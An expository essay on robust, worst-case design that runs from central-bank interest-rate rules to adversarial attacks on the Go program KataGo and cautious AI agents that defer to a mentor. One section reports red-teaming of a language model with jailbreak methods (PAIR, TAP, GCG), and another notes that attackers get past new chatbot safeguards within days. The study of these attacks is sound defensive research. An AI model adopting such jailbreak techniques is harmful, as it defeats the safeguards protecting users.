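For any disturbance w, the bank's total loss from x² + u² is at most Px², evaluated at the starting x, plus γ² times the total of w². This is a graded guarantee like those of Ben-Tal and colleagues, with γ² as the slope. If x starts at zero, the first term vanishes and the guarantee becomes an H-infinity bound, with γ as the limit on amplification. The game has no solution at γ = 1, because the bank can hold inflation steady against a constant push only by pushing back equally hard. Then u² alone equals w², and the deviation x raises the loss above w².

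Hedging strengthens the response because the opponent chooses w in proportion to x, so each deviation adds to its own growth. At γ = 1.25 the growth rate is 1.07, which a response of 1 can't stabilize but a response of 1.67 can. The bank is preparing for an economy in which rising inflation tends to keep rising, so a weak response is more dangerous than a strong one.

A delay changes which response is dangerous. If the bank's action takes effect after a delay, the loop is stable as long as the response multiplied by the delay is below π/2. With time measured in years and a delay of 1.2 years, the unhedged bank still brings inflation back to target, but the bank that hedged with γ = 1.25 produces swings that grow without limit. As with the gains of 2 and 20 in the earlier example, the hedge reduced the tolerance for an error that the small-gain guarantee doesn't cover.

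### How strongly should interest rates respond?

Economists usually compare monetary policies by writing each as a Taylor rule. The rule raises the interest rate by a fixed amount for each percentage point of inflation above target, and by another amount for each percentage point by which output exceeds its sustainable level. In 1993, John Taylor suggested amounts of 1.5 and 0.5 percentage points.

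In *Robust Monetary Policy under Model Uncertainty in a Small Model*, Onatski and Stock (2002) calculated robust Taylor rules for a two-equation model of the US economy. The results depended heavily on how they described the uncertainty.

| Rule | Response to inflation | Response to output |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor's suggestion | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Optimal, with no doubt about the model | 2.71 | 1.58 |
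| Robust to any mix of shocks and model errors (H-infinity) | 6.42 | 2.75 |
| Robust to changing errors in all the model's coefficients | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Robust to changing errors only in how interest rates affect output and output affects inflation | 3.0 | 1.73 |

The H-infinity rule reacts to inflation more than twice as strongly as the rule for a bank with no doubts about its model. Onatski and Stock explain that an unstable economy in which monetary policy has almost no effect is especially bad for the bank, and that the bank needs an aggressive rule to guard against it. But if the model is nearly right, the same rule makes the economy volatile.

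Adding structure to the uncertainty made the robust rules milder. When the errors could not change over time, the rule that tolerated the largest errors responded to inflation less than the unhedged rule did. Its coefficient on inflation approached 1, the lowest value that keeps the model stable. In a simpler model with doubt only about how output affects inflation, every rule that was optimal for a bank without doubts was already as robust as possible. So hedging can make a bank respond more strongly, less strongly or the same, depending on the errors in the set.

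Noisy data, another common argument for gentle policy, made little difference to the H-infinity rule. With moderate errors in measured inflation and output, the rule's response to inflation stayed between 5.84 and 6.23.

Giannoni (2002), in *Does Model Uncertainty Justify Caution?*, used a model in which households and firms look ahead. The bank knew only a 95 percent confidence interval for how strongly spending responds to interest rates, and another for how strongly inflation responds to output. The worst case had both at their strongest, because shocks then do the most harm. With the bank's response to output fixed at 0.5, planning for this case raised its best response to inflation from 2.2 to 8.3.

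| | Loss if the best estimates are right | Loss in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Unhedged rule | 2.28 | 3.30 |
| Robust rule | 2.46 | 3.02 |

If these were the only two possibilities, the robust rule would have the lower average loss only if the worst case had a probability above about 40 percent. Giannoni describes the robust bank as more cautious than Brainard's, because it cares more about bad outcomes, and says this caution makes it more responsive. In this literature, a cautious bank is one that avoids bad outcomes, which may require large actions.

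### How large should the set be?

A bank that lowers γ far enough can end up planning for models that nobody has reason to believe. Hansen and Sargent therefore propose choosing the penalty so that past data could not easily distinguish the worst-case model from the nominal one.

They measure this with the detection-error probability. Suppose a data set is equally likely to have come from the nominal model or the worst-case model, and a statistician picks the model that makes the data more likely. The detection-error probability is the chance that the statistician picks the wrong one. It is 0.5 if the two models are identical, and it falls as the models differ more or the amount of data grows.

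Hansen and Sargent tried this on Laurence Ball's model of an open economy with 147 observations. For a moderate degree of hedging, the detection-error probability was 0.25, which they considered high enough to make the worst-case model worth guarding against. In that model, shocks that Ball had assumed to be independent became persistent, so the robust rule moved interest rates more aggressively. It did slightly worse than the ordinary rule when Ball's model was right and better when the shocks were distorted.

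Such errors are small. If the worst-case model differs from the nominal one only by a constant shift in the average shock, a detection-error probability of 0.25 with 147 observations corresponds to a shift of 0.11 standard deviations. With four times as much data, the statistician would miss that shift only about 9 percent of the time. With the original 147 observations, the statistician would miss a shift of one standard deviation less than once in a billion tries.

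### Sims's objection

Christopher Sims thought economists were guarding against the wrong errors. His 2001 paper *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* discussed earlier versions of the work by Giannoni, by Onatski and Stock, and by Hansen and Sargent. These all considered small deviations from a convenient central model while making strong assumptions about more important matters. Sims warned that the "rhetoric of robustness" could lead policymakers to pay less attention to errors that are technically inconvenient or controversial.

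The neglected questions included whether inflation has a lasting effect on output and whether a deflationary spiral could escape the bank's control. Interest rates can't fall far below zero, so a bank that aims for very low inflation may have no room left to cut when the economy weakens. Control of the price level then passes largely to the government's tax and spending decisions. The models left this out because they were linear approximations, valid only near normal conditions, much as an aircraft's stability margins assume that its control surfaces have not reached their limits.

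Sims also showed that models written only in terms of deviations from normal leave out part of the effect of the uncertainty they do include. Suppose the bank in the earlier example must offset a steady 4 points and a fluctuation of 1 point. Brainard's formula reduces both responses by 20 percent, so the steady response falls by 0.8 points and the response to the fluctuation falls by 0.2 points. A model of deviations includes only the 0.2-point reduction.

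Seven years later, in December 2008, the Federal Reserve cut its rate to almost zero and kept it there until December 2015. The deflationary spiral did not follow, but for seven years the floor limited ordinary interest-rate policy, a limit that none of the criticized models had allowed for.

Judging by Giannoni's figures, hedging could have brought the bank closer to this limit. The robust rule raises the standard deviation of the interest rate from 2.6 to 3.1 percentage points when the best estimates are right. If the rate averages 5 percent and follows a bell curve, the robust rule would set a negative rate about 5.2 percent of the time, compared with 2.7 percent for the unhedged rule. Giannoni's loss function penalizes volatile interest rates, and Giannoni gives the floor as one possible reason. But the penalty is the same whether or not the rate is near zero, and the robust bank accepts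 more volatility in exchange for steadier inflation and output. It is less clear whether this would do harm, since a bank near the floor may be right to cut early.

Sims also raised a more basic objection, that worst-case choices can violate the sure-thing principle. This principle holds that someone who would prefer an option whether or not some event happens should prefer it before knowing whether the event happens. A person who violates it can accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Sims therefore regarded worst-case design as a useful shortcut for finding beliefs a policymaker might hold, which the policymaker should then examine.

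Kuester and Wieland (2005) made this kind of check in *Insurance Policies for Monetary Policy in the Euro Area*, using four models that the European Central Bank relied on for policy analysis. Full insurance against all four lowered expected performance only moderately. But a bank that maximized expected performance would have chosen the same policy only if it placed much of its confidence in one of the models.

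### Would large errors be noticed?

The detection standard suggests a reply to Sims, which is that large errors should show up in the data, so the bank can correct its nominal model and needs to hedge only against what remains. This is a good answer for errors that affect every observation, because a central bank whose model was wrong by a full standard deviation every quarter would find out quickly.

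It is a poor answer for a sudden, irreversible loss. Suppose the nominal model rules out a financial collapse, while the true chance is 0.5 percent per quarter. The chance of seeing no collapse in 147 quarters is then 48 percent. If both models are equally likely at the start, a statistician who chooses the collapse model only after seeing a collapse will be wrong about 24 percent of the time. By this measure, the collapse model is as hard to rule out as the worst-case model that Hansen and Sargent thought worth guarding against. The first observation that reveals the error is also the loss itself, which is not the case for a wrong coefficient.

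Hansen and Sargent's set would still exclude the collapse model. They require every alternative to give positive probability to the same events as the nominal model. They measure distance by relative entropy, which is the average log of how much more likely data generated by the alternative are under the alternative than under the nominal model. If the nominal model gives an event zero probability, any alternative that allows the event is infinitely far away. The exclusion follows from how the set is defined, so it would hold even if the bank had no data.

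They also describe errors that no amount of data can expose. A government's model may fit everything that happened under past policies but be wrong about what would happen under a policy the government has never tried. Critics of such a model must argue from theory or wait for unprecedented events to show that it is wrong.

### When every listed model may be wrong

Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, start from a set of models that each have a substantive justification, such as rival theories of inflation. Ordinary worst-case design assumes that one of them is true. Their decision-maker treats all of them as simplifications and also considers models outside the set, with a penalty that grows with distance. In terms of losses, each action receives the score

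largest value, over all models, of: expected loss − λ × distance to the nearest listed model

and the decision-maker chooses the action with the lowest score. If λ is very large, only the listed models matter, and the rule becomes ordinary worst-case design. If the set contains a single model, the rule becomes a penalty of Hansen and Sargent's kind.

Suppose a bank chooses between a bold policy and a careful one. The bold policy loses 1 in a normal year and 100 in a collapse, while the careful policy loses 1.5 and 10. The bank has two models, which put the chance of a collapse at 0.1 and 0.2 percent a year. The last two columns use relative entropy as the distance.

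| | Worst case over the two models | Score with λ = 100 | Score with λ = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold policy | **1.20** | **1.34** | 1.86 |
| Careful policy | 1.52 | 1.52 | **1.52** |

The bank chooses the bold policy under ordinary worst-case design, and also when it is only mildly concerned that both models are wrong. With λ = 40, it switches to the careful policy. Under the worst model for the bold policy, the chance of a collapse is then 2.3 percent a year, more than ten times the higher of the listed figures. Yet a test using 147 quarters of data would fail to distinguish this model from the listed one about 25 percent of the time, so λ = 40 meets the detection standard. The penalty also makes the bank give more weight to severe losses, because a distortion that makes a disaster more likely raises the expected loss more than one that makes a small mistake more likely.

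This protection depends on the listed models giving a collapse some probability, however small. If both models rule it out, every model that allows it is infinitely far from the set, and the bank chooses the bold policy at any value of λ. A different measure of distance, such as how much probability has to move from one outcome to another, would keep the penalty finite. But the bank would still have to include a collapse among the possible outcomes and estimate how much each policy would lose in one.

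## Go programs and other learned systems trained against known attacks

In the central bank's game against an imagined opponent, a formula gives the most damaging disturbance. Image classifiers and game-playing programs are too complicated for such formulas. Researchers instead search for disturbances that make the system fail and train it on the ones they find. They call this adversarial training. The designer picks a family of disturbances, such as every way of changing each pixel of a picture by up to 3 percent, and adjusts the system to make the following quantity small:

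average over the training examples of: largest loss found over the family

Adversarial training is worst-case design by trial and error. Its guarantee is weaker than that of H-infinity control because it covers only the disturbances that the search found, whereas the small-gain theorem covers every error in the uncertainty set. An adversarially trained system can therefore fail inside its uncertainty set as well as outside it.

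The board game Go is a good place to study this because its rules define every move an opponent can make. Players take turns placing stones and try to surround territory and each other's stones. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. In idealized versions of self-play, a program's strategy approaches an equilibrium that no opponent can exploit. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested how close KataGo had come to such an equilibrium.

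### An attacker that loses to amateurs

The researchers froze a copy of KataGo and trained a second program to beat it. The attacker could make only legal moves, but it could run KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies. It started by playing randomly against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

The first attacker exploited a flaw in how KataGo determined that a game was over, and won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead search. The researchers then added a hand-written rule that removed the flaw, and the attacker lost its next 1,000 games. The repaired version won about 46 percent of its games against the original, so the repair weakened KataGo only slightly.

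Next, they trained a new attacker against the repaired version. This attacker exploits a flaw in KataGo, which misjudges the safety of some large groups of stones that form a ring. KataGo is much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move, but at that setting the attacker won 95.7 percent of games against the repaired version and 97.3 percent against the original. The original therefore already had this weakness, and the repair did not protect against it. Even at 10 million positions per move, which takes more than an hour on a high-end home computer, KataGo lost 72 percent of 50 games.

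The attacker plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it easily. Its strategy works only because of a weakness in KataGo, but people can learn it. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, including one in which the bot had a nine-stone head start. For comparison, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, had a two-stone head start when he beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026. *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金*, from the Hong Kong outlet 信報財經新聞 (2026), describes the deciding game as a contest over territory without fierce fighting.

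For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the decisive capture. A safeguard triggered by an uncertain estimate would therefore have come too late.

### Three defences

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of the self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023, the attacker lost all 50 test games against a version that searched only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, using about half as much computing as before. It won 47 percent of games against the retrained KataGo, which searched 4,096 positions per move, by exploiting the same weakness in a slightly different way.

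Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new attackers against each. The first was Wu's ongoing training on hand-picked positions. For the second, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. The third was a new Go program they built with a vision transformer, a type of network that relates distant parts of the board more directly than KataGo's convolutional network does.

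| Defence | Attacker | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 | New type of attack | 512 | 91% |
| | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-picked positions, May 2024 | Another ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| | Fresh attacker | 512 | 81% |
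| Vision transformer | Original, retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

Each defence trained on known attacks worked against those attacks. In February 2024 Wu added positions from the two December 2023 attackers to KataGo's training, and by May their win rates had fallen from 91 to 0 percent and from 65 to 3 percent. The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, calls defending against any fixed attack "quick and easy". But another attacker then won more than half its games against the May version, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.

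The nine rounds gave partial protection. The final version of KataGo lost only a few percent of games to the attackers it had trained against. The fresh attacker had no access to the intermediate versions and was trained with less than 5 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. It won 81 percent of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but only 4 percent when KataGo examined 4,096.

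The vision transformer program had the same weakness, which rules out Wu's suggestion that the weakness arises because convolutional networks evaluate groups of stones by a local method that fails on large ones. The transformer lost 2.5 percent of games even to the original attacker, which had never trained against it. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play, since a program that meets only opponents that play as it does is unlikely to explore unusual positions.

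### Old weaknesses or new ones?

A hardened program can lose to a new attack because the hardening either left an old weakness in place or created a new one. If the unhardened program also loses to the same attacker, the hardening failed to generalize but didn't create the weakness.

Most of the evidence from KataGo suggests that hardening failed to generalize, rather than that it created new weaknesses. The nine-round experiment began with the unhardened program, and attackers trained against later versions also beat earlier ones. Wu found that older networks also misjudged the positions from the new type of attack of December 2023. That attack had been a better candidate for a weakness created by hardening, because it might have worked only on recent networks. Wu's comparison is strongest for networks that predate the start of adversarial training in December 2022.

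Wu gives a plausible reason in a comment on *Beyond the Board: Exploring AI Robustness Through Go*. Ring-shaped groups are rare in self-play, and they vary so much in size, connections and contents that the network has too little data to learn them well. Its training on ordinary fights doesn't carry over to them. Any one attacker finds one or two of the resulting flaws and has no reason to look for the rest. The new type of attack involves a shape that is common in normal games, but a rule against repeating earlier positions almost never affects it there. Wu found that the network's predictions for these positions did not change with the version of the rule, even though the version decided the game.

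Self-play therefore concentrates learning on the positions that strong players usually reach, much as Carlson and Doyle's forester concentrates firebreaks where sparks are common. This supports HOT's account of how optimization leaves rare cases unprotected, but not the claim that hedging creates weaknesses, because the program had this weakness before anyone hardened it.

The hardening also made KataGo weaker against ordinary strong opponents. After nine rounds, it lost 66 percent of games to the unhardened version it had started from, with both searching 4,096 positions per move. At the same search depth, the last round's attacker won 59 percent of games against the hardened version, while the original attacker had won 97 percent against the unhardened one. A user who expects specialized attackers might therefore still prefer the hardened version.

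### Different networks and more varied opponents

A better network design can sometimes avoid that trade-off. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju and colleagues (2025) trained a network that alternated convolutional and transformer layers on a million human games. It won 60.9 percent of its games against four versions of KataGo, compared with 53.6 percent for a purely convolutional network trained on the same data. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, the estimated success rate of the ring attack was 24 percent against the new network and 70 percent against the convolutional one. Neither network had trained against the attack, so the improvement came from the design. But these 24 games are a fixed test, and KataGo's retrained versions also did well against the original attacker before new attackers beat them.

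As another remedy, Tseng and colleagues suggested training against a varied population of opponents instead of copies of the same program. *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026) reports a test of this idea in a fighting game. Nearly all the programs trained with two-player methods, including two that use populations, were harder to exploit than one trained alone. But a newly trained opponent eventually won more than half its games against every one of them, and human players could beat them fairly consistently with a simple defensive strategy.

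Methods that make self-play more stable can also do harm. *GARIP* (2026) keeps a learning program close to a running average of its past versions. This prevents it from cycling between strategies, as when a rock-paper-scissors player keeps switching to whatever beat the last move. Programs trained this way were harder to exploit in Connect Four and Othello. But in a game where ordinary self-play doesn't cycle, the ordinary program was the hardest to exploit, and a newly trained opponent won only 25 percent of games against it. The added stability only made the program play worse in that game. The comparison includes an unhardened program, so it is evidence that a safeguard can increase exploitability.

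All these opponents obey the rules of the game. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) studied a disturbance outside the rules, in which an adversary removes some of a player's legal actions at important moments. Programs that had learned poker and other games by self-play did badly, and further training did not restore their performance. Removing actions strategically did 2.2 times as much damage as removing them at random in the smallest of the related poker games, and 4.8 times as much in the largest. Nobody had hardened these programs, so this too is a failure to generalize.

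### From one kind of attack to another

Image recognition has a longer history of the same cycle. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) describes how researchers first trained classifiers to resist attacks that calculate a harmful change to a picture in a single step. Attackers then switched to several smaller steps. Another defence countered those attacks, but it was broken too. The paper concludes that such defences protect against specific attacks and typically give no resistance to other kinds.

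Whether protection carries over depends on which features the classifier learns to rely on. Suppose a classifier scores a picture by adding up evidence, and a positive total means the right answer. One strong cue contributes 3 points, and 100 faint cues contribute 0.1 points each. An ordinary classifier uses all of them and scores 13. If the listed attack can change every cue by up to 0.2 points, it can reverse every faint cue, so the best defence is to use only the strong one.

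| Change to the picture | Ordinary classifier | Hardened classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 3 |
| Every cue reduced by 0.2 (listed) | −7.2 | 2.8 |
| Half the faint cues reduced by 0.4 | −7 | 3 |
| Strong cue reduced by 5 | 8 | −2 |

The hardening also protects against larger changes to fewer faint cues, even though those changes were not on the list. But it makes the classifier fail when a sticker covers the strong cue, a case the ordinary classifier would still have gotten right.

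Real classifiers are harder to analyse, but their robustness also varies with the type of attack. Tseng and colleagues cite image studies in which vision transformers resisted small changes modestly better than convolutional networks, though other studies dispute this. They also cite a finding that transformers are more vulnerable to changes within a single patch of the image. These studies compare network designs, so they don't isolate the effect of adversarial training.

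Language models provide more direct evidence. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) used a method called AdvGame to train one model to write prompts that draw out harmful answers and another to resist them. The researchers then attacked the second model, a version of Qwen, with three established methods. PAIR and TAP write readable prompts, as the training attacker did, while GCG searches for strings of characters that may make no sense to a reader.

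| Attack | Success against original model | Success after AdvGame training |
|---|---|---|
| Training attacker | 55.6% | 11.3% |
| PAIR | 45.0% | 7.2% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 10.0% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 25.3% |

The hardened model resisted all three methods better than the original did. Training cut the readable attacks' success rates to between a sixth and a fifth of their original level, but GCG's only to about two-fifths. Training against one kind of attack can therefore help against others, and in these results it helped most against those that resembled the training attack.

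### Training over a range of simulators

Robots usually learn in simulation, because they would break too often learning in the real world. No simulator is exactly right, so researchers often train a robot's policy (its rule for choosing actions) over a range of simulators or against an opponent that disturbs the robot. They call this robust reinforcement learning.

How well such a policy does outside its range depends on the kind of disturbance. The unstable plant from earlier, in which the rate of change of y is y + u, shows this. Suppose three learners each choose a gain k, and the penalty is the total over time of the squared deviation plus the squared control signal. The first trains only on the nominal simulator, where the control has strength 1. The other two minimize their worst penalty over simulators in which the control is weaker. None of the simulators includes the two lags of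 0.1 seconds. The table gives the total penalty for correcting a deviation of 1.

| Strengths in training | Learned gain | Cost at strength 1 | Cost at strength 0.4 | Cost at strength 1 with lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 2.4 | 2.4 | No limit | 3.6 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 13.6 | 5.5 |
| 0.1 to 1 | 20 | 10.6 | 28.7 | No limit |

Hedging against weak control also helps when the control is somewhat weaker than planned. The middle policy still works at a strength of 0.4, outside its training range, where the unhedged policy fails. The ranking reverses with the lags. Each widening of the training range raises the cost, and a gain of 20 again makes the plant unstable. How well hedging appears to generalize therefore depends on whether a study tests weaker control or lags.

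Researchers can also let an algorithm choose which conditions to train on. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MAESTRO, which selects the environment and the opponent together because a policy may handle each separately and still fail on the combination. The algorithm selects from environments and opponents that the designer made available, so it searches that set more thoroughly but doesn't add to it.

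### Continual stress-testing

The retrained KataGo won all 50 games against the original attack, so it would have passed a fixed test based on that attack. Jin and Lee (2025) worry about this kind of false assurance in *Position: AI Safety Must Embrace an Antifragile Perspective*. They argue that developers should keep testing AI systems with new attacks and rare events after release, and that each test should leave the system better able to handle the next. They borrow the word "antifragile" from the writer Nassim Taleb, who uses it for things that improve under stress.

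Their mathematical argument assumes that an agent picks the policy that looks best in its own model of the world. The "robustness gap" is how much worse that policy really does than the best one available. Suppose the agent expects its policy to earn 100, but it really earns 20. The agent's model estimates that the truly best policy would earn 90, and this estimate is off by at most 5. That policy would therefore really earn at least 85, so the gap is at least 65. More data of the usual kind won't close the gap if the agent's model keeps treating the disastrous outcomes as impossible, which was also the problem for the central bank that ruled out a financial collapse.

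Jin and Lee conclude that catastrophic failures are inevitable in complex systems, but the theorem they rely on shows only that in any setting with at least three states and two steps, someone can construct a wrong model that leads to a disastrous policy. It doesn't show that every agent has such a model, or that the disaster is likely.

The case for continual testing doesn't depend on weaknesses being inevitable, though. Jin and Lee also note that conditions change after release and that attackers often get around a chatbot's new safeguards within days. They argue that regular updates may not be enough, because new weaknesses can appear faster than developers can fix them. Others prefer fixed tests because they simplify certification, but Jin and Lee answer that a rare catastrophe is almost certain to occur over a long enough period. They accept that ordinary robustness may be enough in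 stable, predictable settings, and they want to keep its protections in other settings too.

The nine rounds of training in Go were a small trial of this approach, with mixed results. Later versions of KataGo kept their defences against earlier attacks, partly because games from all the earlier rounds stayed in the training data. Attackers needed more computing to win when KataGo searched deeply. But nine rounds did not cover even all the ring attacks, and KataGo became weaker at ordinary play. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the defence. Tseng and colleagues think a much larger collection of attacks might still produce a full defence, if researchers can find ways to generate them with less computing.

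This kind of testing is also unusually easy in Go, because a program can lose millions of practice games without harming anyone. For systems whose failures do real damage, Jin and Lee recommend testing in simulation or on a small scale, so that developers can recover from any failure. Such tests can miss problems, because a simulator contains only the hazards its builders put into it, and a small trial may never reach the conditions that cause a large failure. Gentle test flights, for example, would not have shown how the Gripen behaved when its control surfaces were moving as fast as they could.

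## Agents that avoid what they do not recognise

Jin and Lee deal with unlisted hazards by continuing to search for them. Another approach is to build an agent that treats unfamiliarity itself as the hazard. Such an agent needs a way to tell when it has no experience of its situation and something safe to do when that happens, but it doesn't need a list of dangers. If hedging can make an agent cautious everywhere, the effect should appear in these designs.

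### A reward function as evidence

Designers often specify what a learning agent should do with a reward function, which scores each outcome. They write the function with particular situations in mind, and an agent that maximizes it in other situations can do damage. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that the agent should treat the stated reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and interpret it in the context of the situations it was written for.

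Their example is a robot that crosses a map to reach a target. The designer expects only dirt and grass, so the stated reward favours short paths and penalizes grass. After deployment the robot encounters lava, and if it takes the reward literally, it drives through the lava when that is the shortest way.

The proposed robot instead considers many possible true rewards. Each is a list of weights w, one for every feature of the terrain. The robot updates its belief in each list by the rule

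belief in w after training ∝ prior belief in w × exp(β w·φ) / Z(w)

φ is the average amount of each feature the robot encounters when it follows the stated reward in the training setting. β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written. A list of weights becomes more probable if the behaviour that the stated reward produces in training scores well under those weights, compared with the behaviour that the other possible rewards would have produced.

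The training map has no lava, so the lava count in φ is zero whatever reward the designer writes. This multiplies the lava weight by zero everywhere in the formula, so the weight drops out. The robot learns a lot about dirt and grass from training, but its belief about lava does not change.

Uncertainty alone doesn't change what the robot does. Suppose each step costs 1 point and the target is worth 10. The short route takes 4 steps and crosses one lava cell, while the detour takes 8 steps and avoids the lava. If the robot considers lava weights of −20, 0 and 20 equally likely, the short route scores −14, 6 or 26, for an average of 6. The detour always scores 2, so a robot that maximizes its average score crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had their robot sample weights from its beliefs and choose the path with the best worst-case score across the sample, which here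 is the detour.

In the experiments, lava covered 5 percent of the test map. The robot reliably avoided it when it had a separate indicator for each terrain. It also did well when it had no lava indicator and saw each cell only as 50 noisy numbers. In another test, lava matched the target on one sensor and grass on the other. This could fool the literal robot, but the cautious one headed for a target that matched on both sensors.

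By the comparison used throughout, hedging helps here even outside the designer's list, because the unhedged robot does worse under the same surprise. The designer had not listed lava, but some of the rewards in the robot's own set already penalized it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the same caution would also keep the robot away from an unfamiliar pot of gold.

### Features the robot does not have

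The results were much worse when the robot first sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target and then planned with those labels. The classifier had no label for lava, so it sometimes labelled a lava cell as a target. The planner then treated that cell as familiar terrain of known value, with little uncertainty left to make it cautious.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also warn that the method can't be expected to work if no reward in the robot's set comes close to the true one. They mention a robot that senses terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue. In their maps the target is yellow, grass is green and lava is red, and in some experiments they valued the target at 1 and grass at −0.2. Yellow on a screen is red plus green, so any reward that is linear in the three colours and gives the target and grass those values must value pure red at 1.2. Every reward left in the set would rate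 lava above the target, and the worst-case planner would send the robot into the lava, just as the literal planner would.

### An agent that respects precedent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, avoided hand-picked features by using an enormous set of models. Their agent, a mathematical idealization, starts with a countable collection of world models, which can include every model a computer could run. Each model predicts the agent's observations and rewards. The agent updates the probability of each model by Bayes' rule, then selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It follows the plan whose lowest expected reward across the selected models is highest.

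Suppose an agent with three models must choose between a shortcut and its usual route. The last two columns show expected rewards.

| World model | Weight | Shortcut | Usual route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both routes are safe | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| The shortcut ends all future reward | 0.07 | 0 | 0.7 |
| The usual route ends all future reward | 0.03 | 0.9 | 0 |

With β at 0.8, only the first model counts and the agent takes the shortcut. With β at 0.95, the second model counts too, and the agent keeps to its usual route. With β at 0.99, all three count and both routes have a worst case of zero, so the agent has no basis for choosing, like the builder who added a meteorite strike to the list of hazards. Cohen and Hutter's agent can instead hand the decision to a mentor, who may be a person or a policy known to be safe.

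The agent also defers to the mentor when the mentor seems likely to do better. It samples one world model and one model of the mentor according to their weights, and defers if the mentor's expected reward in that world exceeds the agent's worst-case expected reward by more than a random margin.

The main safety theorem concerns any event E that a program can recognize from the record of observations and actions, within set limits on time and memory. For each such event, the collection contains a twin of the true world, identical to it until E happens, after which reward is zero forever. As long as E has never happened, no observation can tell the twin from the truth, so the twin's weight stays a fixed fraction of the truth's. If β is high enough, the twin is always among the models that count. Causing E then has a worst case of zero, and the agent either does something else or defers. The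 theorem states that

probability that the agent is ever the first to cause E ≤ (1 − β) / (prior weight of the twin)

Nobody has to describe E to the agent or tell it that E is bad, because its uncertainty set includes a disastrous version of everything that has not happened yet. The central bank's models, by contrast, could rule out a financial collapse.

The drawback is that the same formula can require a β extremely close to 1. If the twin starts with a weight of one in a million, keeping the probability below 1 percent takes a β of 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter point out that letting the mentor make all the decisions for a long period would raise the weights before the agent takes over. The theorem also assumes that the collection contains the true world, since the twin keeps its weight only because the true world keeps its own. Cohen and Hutter regard this assumption as harmless if the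 collection contains every computable model, but then nobody can carry out the calculations.

A cautious agent can still learn to do better than its mentor. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads and tails, although heads gives twice the reward. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β.

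### Raising the stakes instead of planning for the worst

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a later design that produces similar caution in an agent that maximizes expected reward. Real rewards range from 0 to 1, but the agent's prior allows rewards as low as −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying anything new and a great deal to lose. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value drops to −1 or below. If L is 999, a 0.2 percent chance of permanent disaster is enough for the mentor to take over.

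The safety result is firmer than Cohen and Hutter's because it holds with certainty. Let K be the length, in bits, of the shortest program that recognizes an event. If L is at least 2 to the power K plus a constant, the agent never causes the event until a mentor has done so. Each extra bit of K therefore doubles the required L.

Ebtekar and Cohen also bound how far the agent falls short of its best mentor while it learns, which the earlier paper could not do. But the main terms of the bound grow with the square of L. The agent trivially can't lose more than all the reward on offer, and when L is 1,000, the new bound is weaker than that limit until at least 2 × 10²⁰ steps have passed. The agent may do far better than its bound, but nobody has tested this, since the ideal version can't be computed.

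An agent this sensitive to novelty also reacts when the novelty is harmless. The number of the current step is part of the record, so a sufficiently large L makes the agent hand over at step 1,000,000 just because that number has a short description. Because the agent can't tell good novelty from bad, it can't be the first to achieve a result that needs more skill than its mentors have. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more capable or more adventurous mentors, if someone can verify that they are safe.

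### What it takes to ask for help

Both designs need a prior over whole worlds. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses a measure of similarity instead. In each round, the agent sees an input described by n numbers and either acts or asks a mentor. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding it in every round. The agent never sees the payoffs and learns only from the mentor's answers.

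The central assumption is local generalization, which means that if the agent uses the mentor's action for one input on another, the extra risk is at most a constant times the distance between the two inputs. With this assumption alone, any agent that asks the mentor in a shrinking share of rounds is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Plaut and colleagues show this by dividing the inputs into many small sections, each with its own right action, so that the agent learns nothing about one section from an answer in another.

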